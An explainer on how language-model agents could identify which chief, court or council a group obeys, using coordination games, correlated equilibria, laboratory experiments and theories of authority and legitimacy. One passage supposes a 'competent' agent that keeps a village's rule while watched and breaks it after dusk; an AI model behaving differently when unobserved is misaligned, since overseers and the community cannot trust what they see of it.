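# How language-model agents recognise sanctioning institutions and use them to choose among equilibria

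## What is a sanctioning institution, and why would an agent need to recognise one?

A sanctioning institution is an arrangement that defines which acts the members of a group should punish, or that punishes those acts itself. Courts, councils of elders and village chiefs are examples. Social scientists study these institutions because they help explain how self-interested people settle on common rules. AI researchers have recently begun to ask whether language-model agents can find and use them too. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, reads a written description of a situation and chooses actions.

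Suppose such an agent joins a village of five growers. Every morning chief A tells everyone to pick apples, and chief B tells everyone to pick bananas. The growers criticise anyone who picks the wrong crop, but nobody has told the newcomer which chief they listen to. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) tests language-model agents, which it calls generative agents, in a simulated farm much like this village.

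### The village as a game

Suppose a day's bananas are worth 12 to whoever picks them and a day's apples 10, and each critic lowers the payoff of the person criticised by 1, through lost standing or an unpleasant evening. If all five growers pick apples and criticise anyone who does not, a newcomer gets 12 − 5 = 7 for picking bananas and 10 for picking apples. No established grower gains by switching either. An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice, so "everyone picks apples" is one. The growers could equally all pick bananas and criticise apple pickers. The newcomer would then get 12 for bananas and 10 − 5 = 5 for apples, so "everyone picks bananas" is also an equilibrium.

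In game theory, a coordination game has several equilibria, and the players want to end up in the same one. Equilibrium selection is the problem of which one they will reach, and the prices do not determine the answer. Everybody would be better off in the banana village, but in the apple village a lone grower who switches to bananas loses by it, and so does a newcomer who plants them after correctly working out that they are the better crop.

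The criticism in this story is a sanction, meaning any penalty that someone imposes on another for an act. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute on AI agents and democracy counts mockery, disapproval, exclusion and ostracism as sanctions, along with physical injury and material loss. The criticism is also third-party punishment, because the newcomer's bananas have not harmed the critics. A grower who punishes someone for stealing his apples is retaliating, and may be following only his own sense of right and wrong. Third-party punishers apply a standard they share with the rest of the group.

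### Why almost any rule can hold

Whatever the crop, breaking the rule stops being worthwhile once the critics' combined penalties exceed the gain from breaking it. With bananas worth 12 and apples worth 10, three critics are enough to protect the apple rule. If the village had settled on plums worth 9, it would need four.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, made this point in general form in their 1992 paper *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. The hard part was explaining why anyone would criticise others, which the sums above take for granted, since criticising someone also leaves the critic worse off. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain, people who punish defectors benefit the whole group, so members who keep the rule but leave the punishing to others can exploit them. One of the 1992 models addressed this problem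 by having punishers also punish those who fail to punish. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* recounts that, under that assumption, punishment could stabilise any behaviour.

That paper later calls the assumption questionable for real people and looks for an explanation of human cooperation that doesn't need it. Other modellers have kept the result; *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* cites it to support its own finding that norms help cooperation to evolve when they encourage punishment strongly enough. The disagreement is about how humans came to cooperate, but the newcomer's case needs only the conditional claim that if the members of a group punish breaches, and punish those who let breaches pass, the content of the rule matters little to its survival. A newcomer therefore cannot work out the rule by asking what would be good for the village.

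### A shared classification and a reason to punish

To keep their rule going, the growers need a common view of which acts deserve criticism, and each of them needs a reason to criticise those acts. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) modelled how a single institution can support both without police. In the model, a seller deals repeatedly with two buyers. Sometimes the seller can cut costs in a way that one of the buyers regards as cheating. The buyers can punish the seller only by not buying for one round. This costs them money too, and it deters the seller only if both do it at once. But each buyer judges cheating by private standards that nobody else can predict. A boycott based on those standards cannot work, because the other buyer does not know when to join in and the seller does not know what to avoid.

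An outsider with no enforcement power can fix this by publicly labelling acts as wrongful or not. Later work calls this arrangement a classification institution. It only announces which acts are punishable, and the members do the punishing. Chiefs A and B are both candidates for the role.

Buyers have a reason to join a boycott because missing one would undermine deterrence. If the seller commits an act that the institution has labelled wrongful and one buyer keeps buying, the other buyer and the seller infer that this buyer no longer finds the labels worth upholding. They stop expecting effective boycotts, and the seller goes back to cutting costs. A buyer who gains enough from deterrence will therefore give up purchases to preserve it. This gain depends on how often the public labels match the buyer's own view of what is wrong.

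This existence proof shows that such an order can sustain itself, but Hadfield and Weingast leave open how one would come about. The incentive also depends on the group being small. With two buyers, either one can wreck the boycott by staying out of it, whereas in a village of five hundred growers one silent critic would hardly be noticed. Signalling about the future also can't fully explain why humans punish, since *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) cites laboratory and field data suggesting that people punish uncooperative partners even in one-shot interactions. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay leaves the motive open, mentioning signalling, an innate taste for punishing wrongdoers, and a norm that obliges members to punish.

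Some evidence suggests that classification and punishment have different effects. In the laboratory sessions and computer simulations of *Punish and Voice*, communicating the norm raised cooperation, and material punishment maintained it. The laboratory participants were people, so the result is not direct evidence about language-model agents.

### Custom and chiefs

A group can classify acts without putting anyone in charge of it. Drivers honk at a driver who won't let others merge, and, as Sarkar and colleagues observe, everyone in the group could state the norm although no one ever announced it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls this kind of classification implicit, and calls an order that rests entirely on it culture. An outsider can learn the classification only by asking people or by watching which tempting acts they reliably avoid and which acts they punish. In her talk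 *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) places discussion around the fire at the implicit end of the range. On her account, such discussion becomes an institution once it settles into a pattern that members can predict.

As groups grow, they need identifiable classifiers such as elders, chiefs and courts. Members become more varied, disagree more about what is acceptable, and meet cases that custom never covered. An identifiable classifier can also change a rule on purpose. A legislature can start requiring seatbelts, and a chief can switch the village from growing apples to growing bananas overnight, as long as the growers still treat the chief's word as the one to follow.

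For Hadfield, a source is authoritative solely because the members all know that everybody else will consult it when deciding what to punish. The authoritative institution is therefore the one whose announcements members actually base their behaviour and sanctions on. Its announcements can work as a correlated equilibrium, a scheme of recommendations that each player prefers to follow if the others follow theirs. An institution can have this authority whether or not its members regard it as legitimate, that is, as entitled to set rules.

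### What the newcomer has to do

The newcomer has to notice the candidate institutions, find out which of them the group obeys, use that institution's announcements to predict sanctions, and decide whether to comply and whether to sanction others.

An agent can easily identify the candidate institutions in a village where two chiefs make speeches every morning. This is harder for an agent that selects suppliers for a large retailer, a case in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. That agent may come across three things that look like classifications: a lower court's finding that a supplier has not paid its taxes, a crowd on social media making the same accusation, and a message from a local official urging the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. Some institutions also govern only part of life. For example, religious groups in the United States may shun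 members who dress immodestly, but they may not violate federal anti-discrimination law.

To find out which institution the group obeys, the newcomer has to pay attention to sanctions. If all five growers come back with apples, they may be following chief A, or the apples may be ripe. Seeing a grower scolded for picking bananas is much better evidence that the group follows chief A. Hadfield objects that many models of normative behaviour account only for compliance, and argues for watching punishment, because punishment sustains the rule.

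Announcements are general, so an agent must also predict how they will be applied to particular cases. Chief A said to pick apples, but the newcomer still has to guess whether the growers will object to someone who gathers fallen fruit or helps a neighbour carry bananas.

Researchers define normative competence as the ability to detect sanctions, work out which acts caused them and adjust one's behaviour. This ability covers most of the task, but it does not determine how an agent will behave when nobody is watching. A competent agent might pick apples while the growers are present and bananas after dusk. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay therefore distinguishes competence from normative compliance, which means keeping to the group's rules even when a breach would go unpunished.

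The same essay argues that AI agents should take part in third-party punishment, for example by refusing to do business with a firm that flouts the law. Otherwise, people would have less reason to obey the law once agents had replaced many of their human trading partners. This normative claim assumes that agents have done the earlier parts of the task well. An agent that mistook chief B for the authoritative one would criticise villagers for following the rule.

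### Why rules learned in training are not enough

Rules are often too local for developers to train them into the model beforehand. Singh cites a 1960 study of Malagasy taboos that identified more than 600 prohibitions and prescriptions, including 48 about eating and handling plants, 94 about animals and 25 about building tombs. Many groups also have what Hadfield calls silly rules, whose content is arbitrary and has no direct effect on anyone's welfare, although she and her co-authors have argued that such rules help to maintain a group's normative structure. An agent cannot derive a silly rule from general principles, so it has to learn the rule from the people who follow it.

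Rules also change, so an agent trained on a full record of the village up to last week would confidently pick the wrong crop if the growers had switched since then.

Rules are incomplete even for the people who live by them. Economists have long held that no contract can cover every situation. People fill the gaps with laws and norms, but these also have gaps and ambiguities, partly because they have to be general to work as rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a supplier who has won a small-claims judgment against a retailer over unpaid bills and now wants the money before delivering the next order. A longer list of principles may not settle how quickly the retailer's agent must pay. Communities have courts and other classifiers to answer such questions as they come up, and an agent that can recognise the right classifier can consult it or predict its answer.

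This argument rests on how norms work in human groups, not on measured failures of trained models. It also leaves a large role for training. A model that has read a great deal about chiefs, courts and village quarrels should find them easier to recognise. Hadfield leaves open whether agents need a special mechanism for attending to punishment.

An agent that ignores the chiefs has to learn the rules from criticism alone. If the only way to discover a rule is to break it, even the best possible learner has to take some punishment first, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay includes this limit in its formal definition of competence. Watching other people get punished is of limited help, because hardly anyone breaks the rule in an orderly village and, as Sarkar and colleagues note, sanctions may not be public. A newcomer who knows that the growers follow chief A can learn the rule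 from the morning's announcement, on the first day and again on the day it changes.

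## How can an announcement select one equilibrium among many?

A chief's speech can settle which crop a whole village plants, even though it changes no prices and harms no one. Each grower wants to plant what the others plant, and the speech gives them all the same reason to expect that the others will plant a particular crop. An example with two growers is enough to show the arithmetic.

### Two growers and a coin

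Ruth and Tom share a cart, and their trader takes only full loads of a single crop. Ruth slightly prefers apples, and Tom prefers bananas. The table lists Ruth's payoff first.

| | Tom picks apples | Tom picks bananas |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth picks apples** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ruth picks bananas** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The players are in equilibrium if both pick apples or both pick bananas. Game theorists call this kind of game Battle of the Sexes. Language models are relatively weak at it, according to earlier work that Sarkar and colleagues cite.

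In a third equilibrium, both growers choose at random. Tom will leave his choice to chance only if he expects to earn the same from both crops. If Ruth picks apples with probability p, Tom expects 2p from apples and 3(1 − p) from bananas, and these are equal when p = 0.6. The same reasoning for Ruth gives a probability of 0.4 that Tom picks apples. They then pick the same crop with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, and each earns 1.2 on average. Either grower would earn more by always giving way to the other, provided both knew which of them would do it.

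Now suppose a chief tosses a fair coin every morning and announces apples for heads and bananas for tails. If both growers obey, they always match, and each earns 3 on half the days and 2 on the other half, or 2.5 on average. If the chief announces bananas and Ruth picks apples anyway, she gets 0 instead of 2, because Tom is picking bananas. Tom faces the same loss if he disobeys on an apple day. Neither gains by disobeying alone, so the chief doesn't need the power to punish them.

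The chief's coin is an example of a correlated equilibrium, an idea that the game theorist Robert Aumann set out in 1974. A mediator draws a combination of actions at random, using odds that everyone knows, and tells each player their own part of it. The scheme is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player, every action a that the player may hear and every alternative b,

average payoff from a, given that the player has heard a ≥ average payoff from b, given that the player has heard a.

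Both averages assume that the other players follow their own recommendations. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' choices are independent of one another.

An announcement can select an equilibrium only if the players expect each other to follow it. Duffy and Feltovich (2010) point out in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* that it is also an equilibrium for everyone to ignore the recommendations. If Tom ignores the chief, Ruth has no reason to listen either. The chief's message also doesn't need to mention crops. In *Coordination via correlation*, Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016) compare messages phrased as actions with messages that have no prior meaning, and in theory either kind can coordinate the players. If both growers took the ringing of a bell to mean apples, it would work as well as a speech.

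Suppose there are two chiefs, A and B, who toss separate coins. Ruth and Tom earn 2.5 each if they both follow the same chief. If Ruth follows A while Tom follows B, they match only half the time and earn 1.25 each, hardly better than the 1.2 they would get with no chief. The growers now have to coordinate on a chief instead of a crop. They still benefit, because once they have settled on a chief, they don't have to solve the problem again whenever the best crop changes. But a newcomer who picks the wrong chief earns half as much as they would have with the right one.

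### Public announcements and private recommendations

When a chief speaks in public, each grower knows what all the others have heard. Obeying is worthwhile only if the announced combination is already an equilibrium. If the chief told Ruth to pick apples and Tom to pick bananas, either of them would gain by switching. A public announcement can therefore only pick one of the game's existing equilibria, or choose among several by a coin toss.

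Private recommendations can do more, as Duffy and Feltovich show with the game of Chicken. Two players each choose whether to stand firm or yield. If both stand firm, they get nothing. If only one stands firm, that player gets 9 and the other gets 3. If both yield, they get 7 each. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each stands firm with probability 0.4 and earns 5.4. A public coin toss that decides who yields raises the average to 6.

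A mediator can do better still by drawing one of three combinations with equal probability (only the first player stands firm, only the second does, or both yield) and telling each player only their own part. A player who hears "stand firm" knows that the other will yield, so obeying brings 9 and disobeying 7. A player who hears "yield" knows only that the other is equally likely to stand firm or yield, so obeying brings (3 + 7)/2 = 5 on average and disobeying (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5. Both players therefore obey, and each averages 6⅓. The instructions must be private because a player told to yield obeys only if the other may have been told to stand firm. If the mediator publicly announced "both yield", each player would stand firm to try to get 9.

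A correlated equilibrium need not be good for anyone, though. Duffy and Feltovich describe a scheme for the same game in which both players are told to stand firm a fifth of the time and each averages only 4.8, yet it still satisfies Aumann's condition. Ruth and Tom have nothing to gain from secrecy, since every match already brings them the largest total available, 5.

Planners sometimes choose to mix existing equilibria even when they could send private recommendations, because the full calculation grows so quickly. In *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure*, Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu (2026) simulated an airport where a coordinator recommended which aircraft five airlines should release for take-off, and each airline could refuse. With n airlines and m options each, there are mⁿ combinations. The full calculation exceeded the four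 minutes available once nine aircraft were waiting, whereas a method that only mixed equilibria finished in time with fourteen. Mixing equilibria produced longer delays than the full calculation but, as traffic increased, shorter ones than first come, first served.

Im and colleagues also allow for a coordinator who misjudges what the airlines want. They require each recommendation to remain worth following with a set probability, such as 95%, when the airlines' true costs differ from the estimates. A village chief can misjudge people in the same way. Ruth obeys the banana announcement because it is worth 2 to her, and if the chief overestimated that value, Ruth might not obey.

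### From crops to punishment

Ruth and Tom never want to pick different crops, but most rules forbid things that someone would gain from doing. Suppose a grower gains 4 by draining water from the common pond at night, and loses 1.5 for each neighbour who shuns him for it. It takes three neighbours to deter him, because he then loses 4.5. Shunning is also unpleasant for the person doing it, so nobody wants to shun him unless at least two others will too. Neighbours who all want the thefts to stop therefore have their own coordination game, in which they need to agree on whom to shun and when, and the announcement "Draining the pond at night is punishable" is about this second game.

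A huge number of punishment plans can sustain cooperation. According to the folk theorem, which Sarkar and colleagues take from a 1986 paper by Fudenberg and Maskin, players who meet indefinitely and care enough about the future can sustain any cooperative outcome by punishing whoever departs from it. Game theorists call such a plan a trigger strategy. The neighbours could shun a thief for a week or a year, after the first theft or the second. Each plan can protect the pond if enough people share it. But if one neighbour shuns at once for a week and two others wait for a second theft, the thief loses only 1.5 for the first offence. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but the neighbours still have to settle on the same plan.

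In the boycott model of Hadfield and Weingast, two buyers face this problem with a seller who sometimes has a chance to cheat one of them. Say the seller charges each buyer a price P, saves c by cheating, and values income in the next period at a fraction δ of income today. A boycott by one buyer costs the seller δ(P − c), and a joint boycott costs twice that. The buyers therefore need each other exactly when

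δ(P − c) < c < 2δ(P − c).

With a price of 10, a saving of 5.5 and δ = 0.9, a boycott by one buyer costs the seller 4.05, which is less than he saved, while a joint boycott costs him 8.1, which is more.

Cooperation starts when one buyer takes the risk of boycotting for two periods and names the institution whose labels she is using. In the second period, the other buyer decides whether to join. If he does, he gives up one period's purchases and is protected from then on, but only against acts that both he and the institution regard as wrongful.

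The required overlap between the institution's standard and each buyer's own can be small. Suppose the goods are worth 15 to a buyer and the seller has a chance to cheat him in one period out of five. Under Hadfield and Weingast's conditions, the second buyer joins if the institution condemns at least 7.4% of the acts he minds. The first buyer gives up two periods and may end up alone, so she needs about 16% if she is certain he will join and 31% if she thinks there is a 50% chance. Sharing a poor standard deters more cheating than each buyer following a perfect private one, which deters none. Less patient buyers would need a closer match.

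Hadfield and Weingast chose not to have the buyers punish anyone who failed to punish, partly because the buyers begin with no common view of what counts as an offence. They note that most earlier models of collective punishment assume such a view.

### The formal version for language-model agents

Sarkar and colleagues generalise this argument. A player faces a *cooperation dilemma* if, under the plan that gives the group the largest total payoff, that player could gain by being the only one to depart from it. The pond is a cooperation dilemma if the thief gains 4 and his neighbours together lose more than 4. Ruth and Tom's game is not one, because either match gives the largest total and neither player gains by being the only one to depart from it.

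The same players also play a *sanction game* alongside the original. Each player chooses a classification function, a rule that labels acts as cooperative or uncooperative, and can punish players whose acts it labels uncooperative. A player's final payoff is u − v, where u is the payoff from the original game and v is the loss from the sanction game. Sarkar and colleagues call this change in payoffs a transform. It resolves the dilemma if sanctions make departing from the plan unprofitable. A classification institution's declarations form a correlated equilibrium of the sanction game if no member gains by using a different classification while the others use the institution's.

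The idea is sound, but the definitions don't quite capture it. Under Definition 2, a transform resolves the dilemma if at least one departure that was profitable before the sanctions is unprofitable after them. Suppose the grower could gain 4 by draining the pond for his own field or 6 by selling the water, and three neighbours would shun him in either case, for a combined penalty of 4.5. The definition counts the dilemma as resolved because watering his field would now lose him 0.5, even though selling the water would still gain him 1.5. It should require that no player has a profitable departure once sanctions are included. Sarkar and colleagues explain that sanctions offset the incentive to deviate, which suggests that this is what they meant.

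The sign convention for v also changes between the transform and Equation 1, which defines the institution's correlated equilibrium. In the transform, v reduces a player's payoff, but Equation 1 requires v to be higher for a member who follows the institution than for one who doesn't. If v still reduces payoffs there, the equation picks out institutions that members would do better to ignore. Sarkar and colleagues explain the equation in terms of gaining utility, so they evidently treat v as a gain there. Reversing the inequality would fix the inconsistency.

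The remaining problem is how Equation 1 averages. Aumann's condition applies after a player has heard a recommendation, so Im and colleagues average over the other players' actions separately for each recommendation a player might receive. Equation 1 averages over the other members' classifications without fixing what the institution has told the member in question. That is closer to a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a weaker concept that Duffy and Feltovich describe in a footnote. There, players decide whether to commit to following the recommendation before they hear it.

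The coarse condition can hold where Aumann's fails. Suppose that each day a chief tells the village to scold apple pickers, banana pickers or plum pickers, with equal probability, and the other members obey. One member gains 3 by obeying on apple and banana days, but only 1 on plum days. Because of an old quarrel, she would gain 2 on plum days by scolding apple pickers instead. Any other disobedience earns her nothing. Following the chief earns her (3 + 3 + 1)/3 ≈ 2.33 on average, while her best fixed habit, scolding apple pickers every day, earns (3 + 0 + 2)/3 ≈ 1.67. She would therefore commit in advance to following the chief, so the coarse condition holds. But Aumann's condition fails because on plum days she disobeys to gain 2 instead of 1.

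The two conditions are equivalent when members have only two classifications to choose from, because a member who always uses the same one then departs from the chief's advice only when the chief recommends the other. A village with five crops has many more possible classifications, so the equivalence need not hold. When the chief speaks in public, the correct condition is that, after each announcement, no member would gain by classifying differently from him as long as the others follow him.

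These repairs leave the main argument intact, but they don't explain why a member would lose anything by keeping quiet. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers keep boycotting because they would otherwise lose the protection of future boycotts. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't examine the incentives to sanction in depth, but still claim that Equation 1 holds once an agent's learning algorithm gives more weight to the right institution. That doesn't follow, because the weights depend on how well each institution predicts criticism, and a chief could predict criticism perfectly even in a village where every critic would be better off staying silent.

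### Do people follow the advice?

In theory, people may either follow a recommendation or ignore it, so economists have run laboratory experiments to see which they do. Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, gave players private recommendations in a version of Chicken. Duffy and Feltovich report that these were followed roughly 80% of the time. The players earned well above the 20.4 that the random equilibrium predicts, but less than the 31.125 they would have averaged if everyone had obeyed.

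Cason and Sharma focused on why people refused to follow recommendations. When they replaced the opponents with robots that always followed recommendations, people played the correlated equilibrium. They did so even when another person received the robot's earnings, which makes envy or generosity an unlikely explanation for the earlier refusals. People had refused because they weren't sure the other player would follow the recommendation.

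In that experiment, the recommendations also promised more money than the game's other equilibria, so players might have followed them for the money. Duffy and Feltovich separated the effect of the recommendations from that of the money with 192 participants, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh. Each played the Chicken game described above for 40 rounds against changing opponents, with recommendations in half of the rounds. Participants knew the odds behind the recommendations and that they were free to ignore them. Each group received recommendations from one of four schemes: the private three-way draw ("good"), the coin toss that decides who yields ("Nash"), the harmful scheme that averages 4.8 ("bad"), and a "very good" scheme that told both players to yield 80% of the time. The very good scheme is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to yield does better by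 standing firm.

| Scheme | Payoff if both always obey | Recommendations followed | Followed in last five rounds | Expected if players ignored them | Payoff earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6.33 | 73% | 76% | 53% | 5.44 |
| Nash | 6.00 | 67% | 70% | 50% | 5.65 |
| Bad | 4.80 | 54% | 53% | 48% | 5.18 |
| Very good | 6.80 | 60% | 51% | 58% | 5.35 |

The fifth column is needed because a player who ignores the computer's recommendations will still match them about half the time. Compared with that baseline, the good and Nash schemes had a clear effect and the bad scheme had a weak one. Players learned to ignore the very good scheme, even though it offered the highest payoff if everyone obeyed. In the bad scheme, so many opponents ignored their recommendations that a player had almost nothing left to gain by following their own.

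Even the successful schemes did little to raise earnings. Without recommendations, players averaged 5.39, and Duffy and Feltovich found no significant differences in payoff among the four schemes. Under the good scheme, both members of a pair followed their recommendations only 53% of the time. These players had a single source of advice and an experimenter who read the rules aloud to everyone, advantages that a newcomer to a village with two chiefs lacks.

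Concerns about fairness can also make an announcement less effective. *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations* (Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal, 2018) used six games in which one player receives a large payoff and the other a small one if both obey, and neither gets anything if they fail to coordinate. Players nearly always followed recommendations that favoured them. Some disobeyed unfavourable ones, giving up a small payoff to stop the other player from getting a large one, and this happened more often when the gap between the payoffs was wider or when disobeying cost them less.

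Anbarcı and colleagues explain this with a model in which a player dislikes getting less than the other player. If α measures the strength of that dislike, a recommendation that gives the player n and the other player a larger amount M is worth n − α(M − n) to the player, who disobeys if this is below zero. Ruth gets 2 on banana days while Tom gets 3, so she would disobey only if α were above 2. They cite an earlier estimate that α is 1 or less for 90% of people. In the most unequal of their games, with payoffs of 13 and 1, anyone with α above 1/12 would disobey an unfavourable recommendation. The model also predicted that people would ask for recommendations less often in the more unequal games, but Anbarcı and colleagues found no such pattern.

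This seems to conflict with Cason and Sharma's finding that social preferences did not explain the refusals. But the experiments used different games, and people can disobey because they doubt that the other player will obey or because they resent a bad deal. A chief whose coin always favoured the same family might lose followers even if nobody doubted that the others would obey.

### Law as a focal point

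Legal scholars have applied the same reasoning to statutes and court rulings. A focal point is an outcome that stands out, so that each person expects the others to choose it. In *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, McAdams and Nadler argue that a law can create self-fulfilling expectations by stating how people will behave. If the law gives the right of way to the driver on the right, a driver on the left has reason to slow down even when no police are nearby and he thinks the rule is silly. In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, McAdams lists publicity among the advantages that legal statements have over other messages. The theory helps explain why people would start following an announcement that they could all ignore, which correlated equilibrium leaves unexplained.

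The theory is hard to test outside the laboratory because real laws usually come with penalties and some respect for the lawmaker. In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler (2003) removed the penalties and had a third party send messages to people playing a version of Chicken. The players had conflicting interests and were free to ignore the messages. Messages that highlighted one equilibrium still tended to produce it, even when an openly random mechanical process chose the message. A human speaker had a significantly stronger effect than the random process only when the experimenters selected the speaker on merit.

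## What makes an institution authoritative, and when is it legitimate?

Speakers chosen on merit had a stronger effect, which suggests that people may care where an announcement comes from, as well as whether others will follow it.

Saying that chief A is in charge of the village could mean three things. It could mean that the growers plant and criticise according to his announcements, which makes him authoritative in the sense used so far. It could mean that the growers believe he is entitled to set the rules, which makes him legitimate in the descriptive sense. Or it could mean that he is entitled to set them, whatever the growers believe, which makes him legitimate in the normative sense. A newcomer can watch what the growers do and ask them what they believe, but neither will settle whether chief A is entitled to set the rules.

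### Obedience, belief and justification

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a gunman to distinguish power from authority. We would say that a clerk who handed over money at gunpoint was obliged to do it, but not that he had an obligation to. Hart was arguing against the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, who defined law as the commands of a sovereign whom people habitually obey and who can punish them. On that definition, a state differs from a gunman only in the reach of its power. The definition leaves out what Hart called the internal point of view, which is the view of people who accept a rule. They use it to judge conduct, including their own, and think that those who break it deserve criticism.

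People also need a way to tell which rules count. Hart's answer was the rule of recognition, a shared test officials use to identify valid rules, such as "whatever the council enacts is law". The test exists because officials use it and criticise colleagues who don't, not because a higher rule makes it valid. In the village, the test might be that whichever crop chief A names at dawn is the crop for the day. Hart thought a legal system needs officials who accept the test and a population that mostly obeys, for any reason, including fear.

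Ronald Dworkin objected that judges often disagree about what makes something law and still argue as if one side were right. If law depends only on what officials agree on, judges should conclude in such cases that no law settles the question. Hart's defenders can reply that a legal system works as long as officials agree about most cases, but this is little help to a newcomer who arrives during a dispute over who has final authority.

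The sociologist Max Weber defined legitimacy in *Economy and Society* (1922) as people's belief that their rulers have a right to command. People also obey out of habit, fear or self-interest, but Weber thought rulers who could count only on these motives were less secure. The belief could rest on tradition, a leader's extraordinary personal qualities, or the legality of the rules under which the leader holds office. An observer can use this definition without approving of anyone's rule. David Beetham objected that it would let a ruler become legitimate through successful propaganda. He argued that legitimacy depends on whether people's own values justify the ruler's power, and that people can be mistaken about this.

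Joseph Raz's test for justified authority, from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), is that a person should normally accept an authority if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by following their own judgement. Ruth and Tom, the growers who share a cart, earn more by following a chief's coin than by choosing at random, so the chief passes this test on the choice of crop. The test applies separately to each matter and each person, so this gives him no authority over whom Ruth marries.

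Critics such as Scott Hershovitz reply that how someone came to rule also matters. A clever outsider who overrode an elected council could pass Raz's test by making better rules than the council did. Raz later restricted the test to matters on which deciding well is more important than deciding for oneself. This restriction helps with Ruth's marriage, but it is less clear that it protects the council.

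### Four hard cases

Suppose chief B inherited his title and the growers agree that he is the rightful chief, but they all plant what chief A announces. B is legitimate in the descriptive sense but has no authority over what anyone does. A newcomer who follows him will be criticised. B also fails Raz's test for now, since he can't help Ruth and Tom match if neither expects the other to listen to him. The growers may still be wrong to ignore him. An agent that judged by titles alone would pick B, and experiments are needed to find out whether language models make this mistake.

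Suppose an armed usurper drives out both chiefs, and everybody plants what he says although nobody thinks he has any right to decide. In one version, the growers obey when his men are near and say nothing when a neighbour carries bananas home at night. His announcements control what they plant but not what they punish, so he has only half of what makes an institution authoritative. In a harsher version, the growers are so frightened that they denounce one another, and he is fully authoritative although nobody considers him legitimate. The harvests would look the same in both versions, so a newcomer could tell them apart only by seeing what the growers do about a breach when the usurper's men are away.

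A laboratory experiment supports the idea that strength can make someone the group's punisher without a vote or title. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, varied the cost of punishing across group members. The players tacitly left the job to the strongest member, even when that member lost money by punishing.

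Traffic lights have plenty of authority, since drivers stop at red and honk at those who don't. But nobody believes the light itself has a right to direct traffic. If drivers credit anyone with that right, it is the highway authority. The light also passes Raz's test easily, because drivers who obey it avoid collisions better than drivers who guess. That justification seems to vanish at three in the morning on an empty road with a clear view, yet many drivers still stop.

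The hardest case is a land dispute that both a village council and a district court claim the right to decide. If officials share a rule that ranks the two, Hart's test identifies which one has authority. If they don't, the newcomer can still ask whose rulings people enforce. The pond thief from the previous section gains 4 and loses 1.5 for each neighbour who shuns him. Four neighbours might shun him, two who follow the council and two who follow the court. If only one body condemns an act, he loses 3 and still gains overall. If both condemn it, he loses 6, which is more than he gains. The effective law in that village is therefore the overlap between the two sets of rulings, and neither body is authoritative on its own.

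### What voluntary punishment demands of an institution

Hadfield and Weingast explain an institution's authority by what makes people willing to punish. In their model, a buyer boycotts only if she expects the institution to condemn enough of the acts she objects to and expects the other buyer to boycott too. They argue that an institution can sustain both expectations if it has certain "legal attributes", most of which also appear in the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's 1964 list of what makes rules law.

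| Attribute | What it means | What it does for the boycott |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | People can apply past rulings and principles to new cases | A buyer can estimate how often the institution will condemn acts that harm her |
| Stability | Today's announcements are a good guide to tomorrow's | Paying for a boycott now buys protection later |
| Prospectivity | Rulings apply to future conduct | The seller knows what to avoid |
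| Congruence | The institution applies its rules as it announced them | Buyers and seller can rely on the announcements |
| Universality | The rules address the interests of everyone whose help the boycott needs | No necessary punisher has a reason to drop out |
| Clarity, consistency and uniqueness | One recognised steward gives one answer to each case | Everyone boycotts the same acts, and a missed boycott has only one explanation |
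| Impersonal, neutral reasoning | The answer does not depend on who works it out | Buyers can predict rulings without having to ask about every case |
| Public reasoning and open process | People can present their own facts and arguments | Buyers gain confidence that the institution will recognise unfamiliar harms |

Having a single institution matters because buyers treat a missed boycott as a sign that the institution has lost support. When two courts disagree, a buyer who doesn't join one court's boycott may be following the other court. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that buyers might cope by waiting for several missed boycotts before losing confidence in the institution, but they haven't proved this, and they expect a group to tolerate only limited ambiguity.

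Some of the attributes have stronger support than others. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute reports that a classification institution must have several of them for a stable equilibrium, and the introduction to the 2012 paper makes nearly as strong a claim. The paper's detailed argument is more cautious. The model assumes clarity and uniqueness, so Hadfield and Weingast claim to have shown only that these are sufficient. Impersonal reasoning is not necessary with two buyers, who could ask the institution about each case. It becomes important because questions are costly and one institution can answer only a limited number. The case for an open process is a conjecture. Generality, stability and universality are most closely linked to the mathematics, because they directly affect whether a buyer expects enough protection to make boycotting worthwhile.

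### Does stability explain legitimacy?

People also expect many of these attributes of a fair court. The buyers in the model want them for purely selfish reasons, not because they value fairness. This is a strength of the model because it explains why people who care only about their own protection might insist on neutral judges and open hearings.

Hadfield and Weingast's model does not explain the belief in legitimacy that Weber described. A buyer can boycott on the institution's word without thinking that the institution has any right to her support. Hadfield and Weingast say that they are studying legal order from outside, not doing moral theory, and elsewhere they call the rule of law "an equilibrium concept". The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also values the legal attributes because they keep a social order stable.

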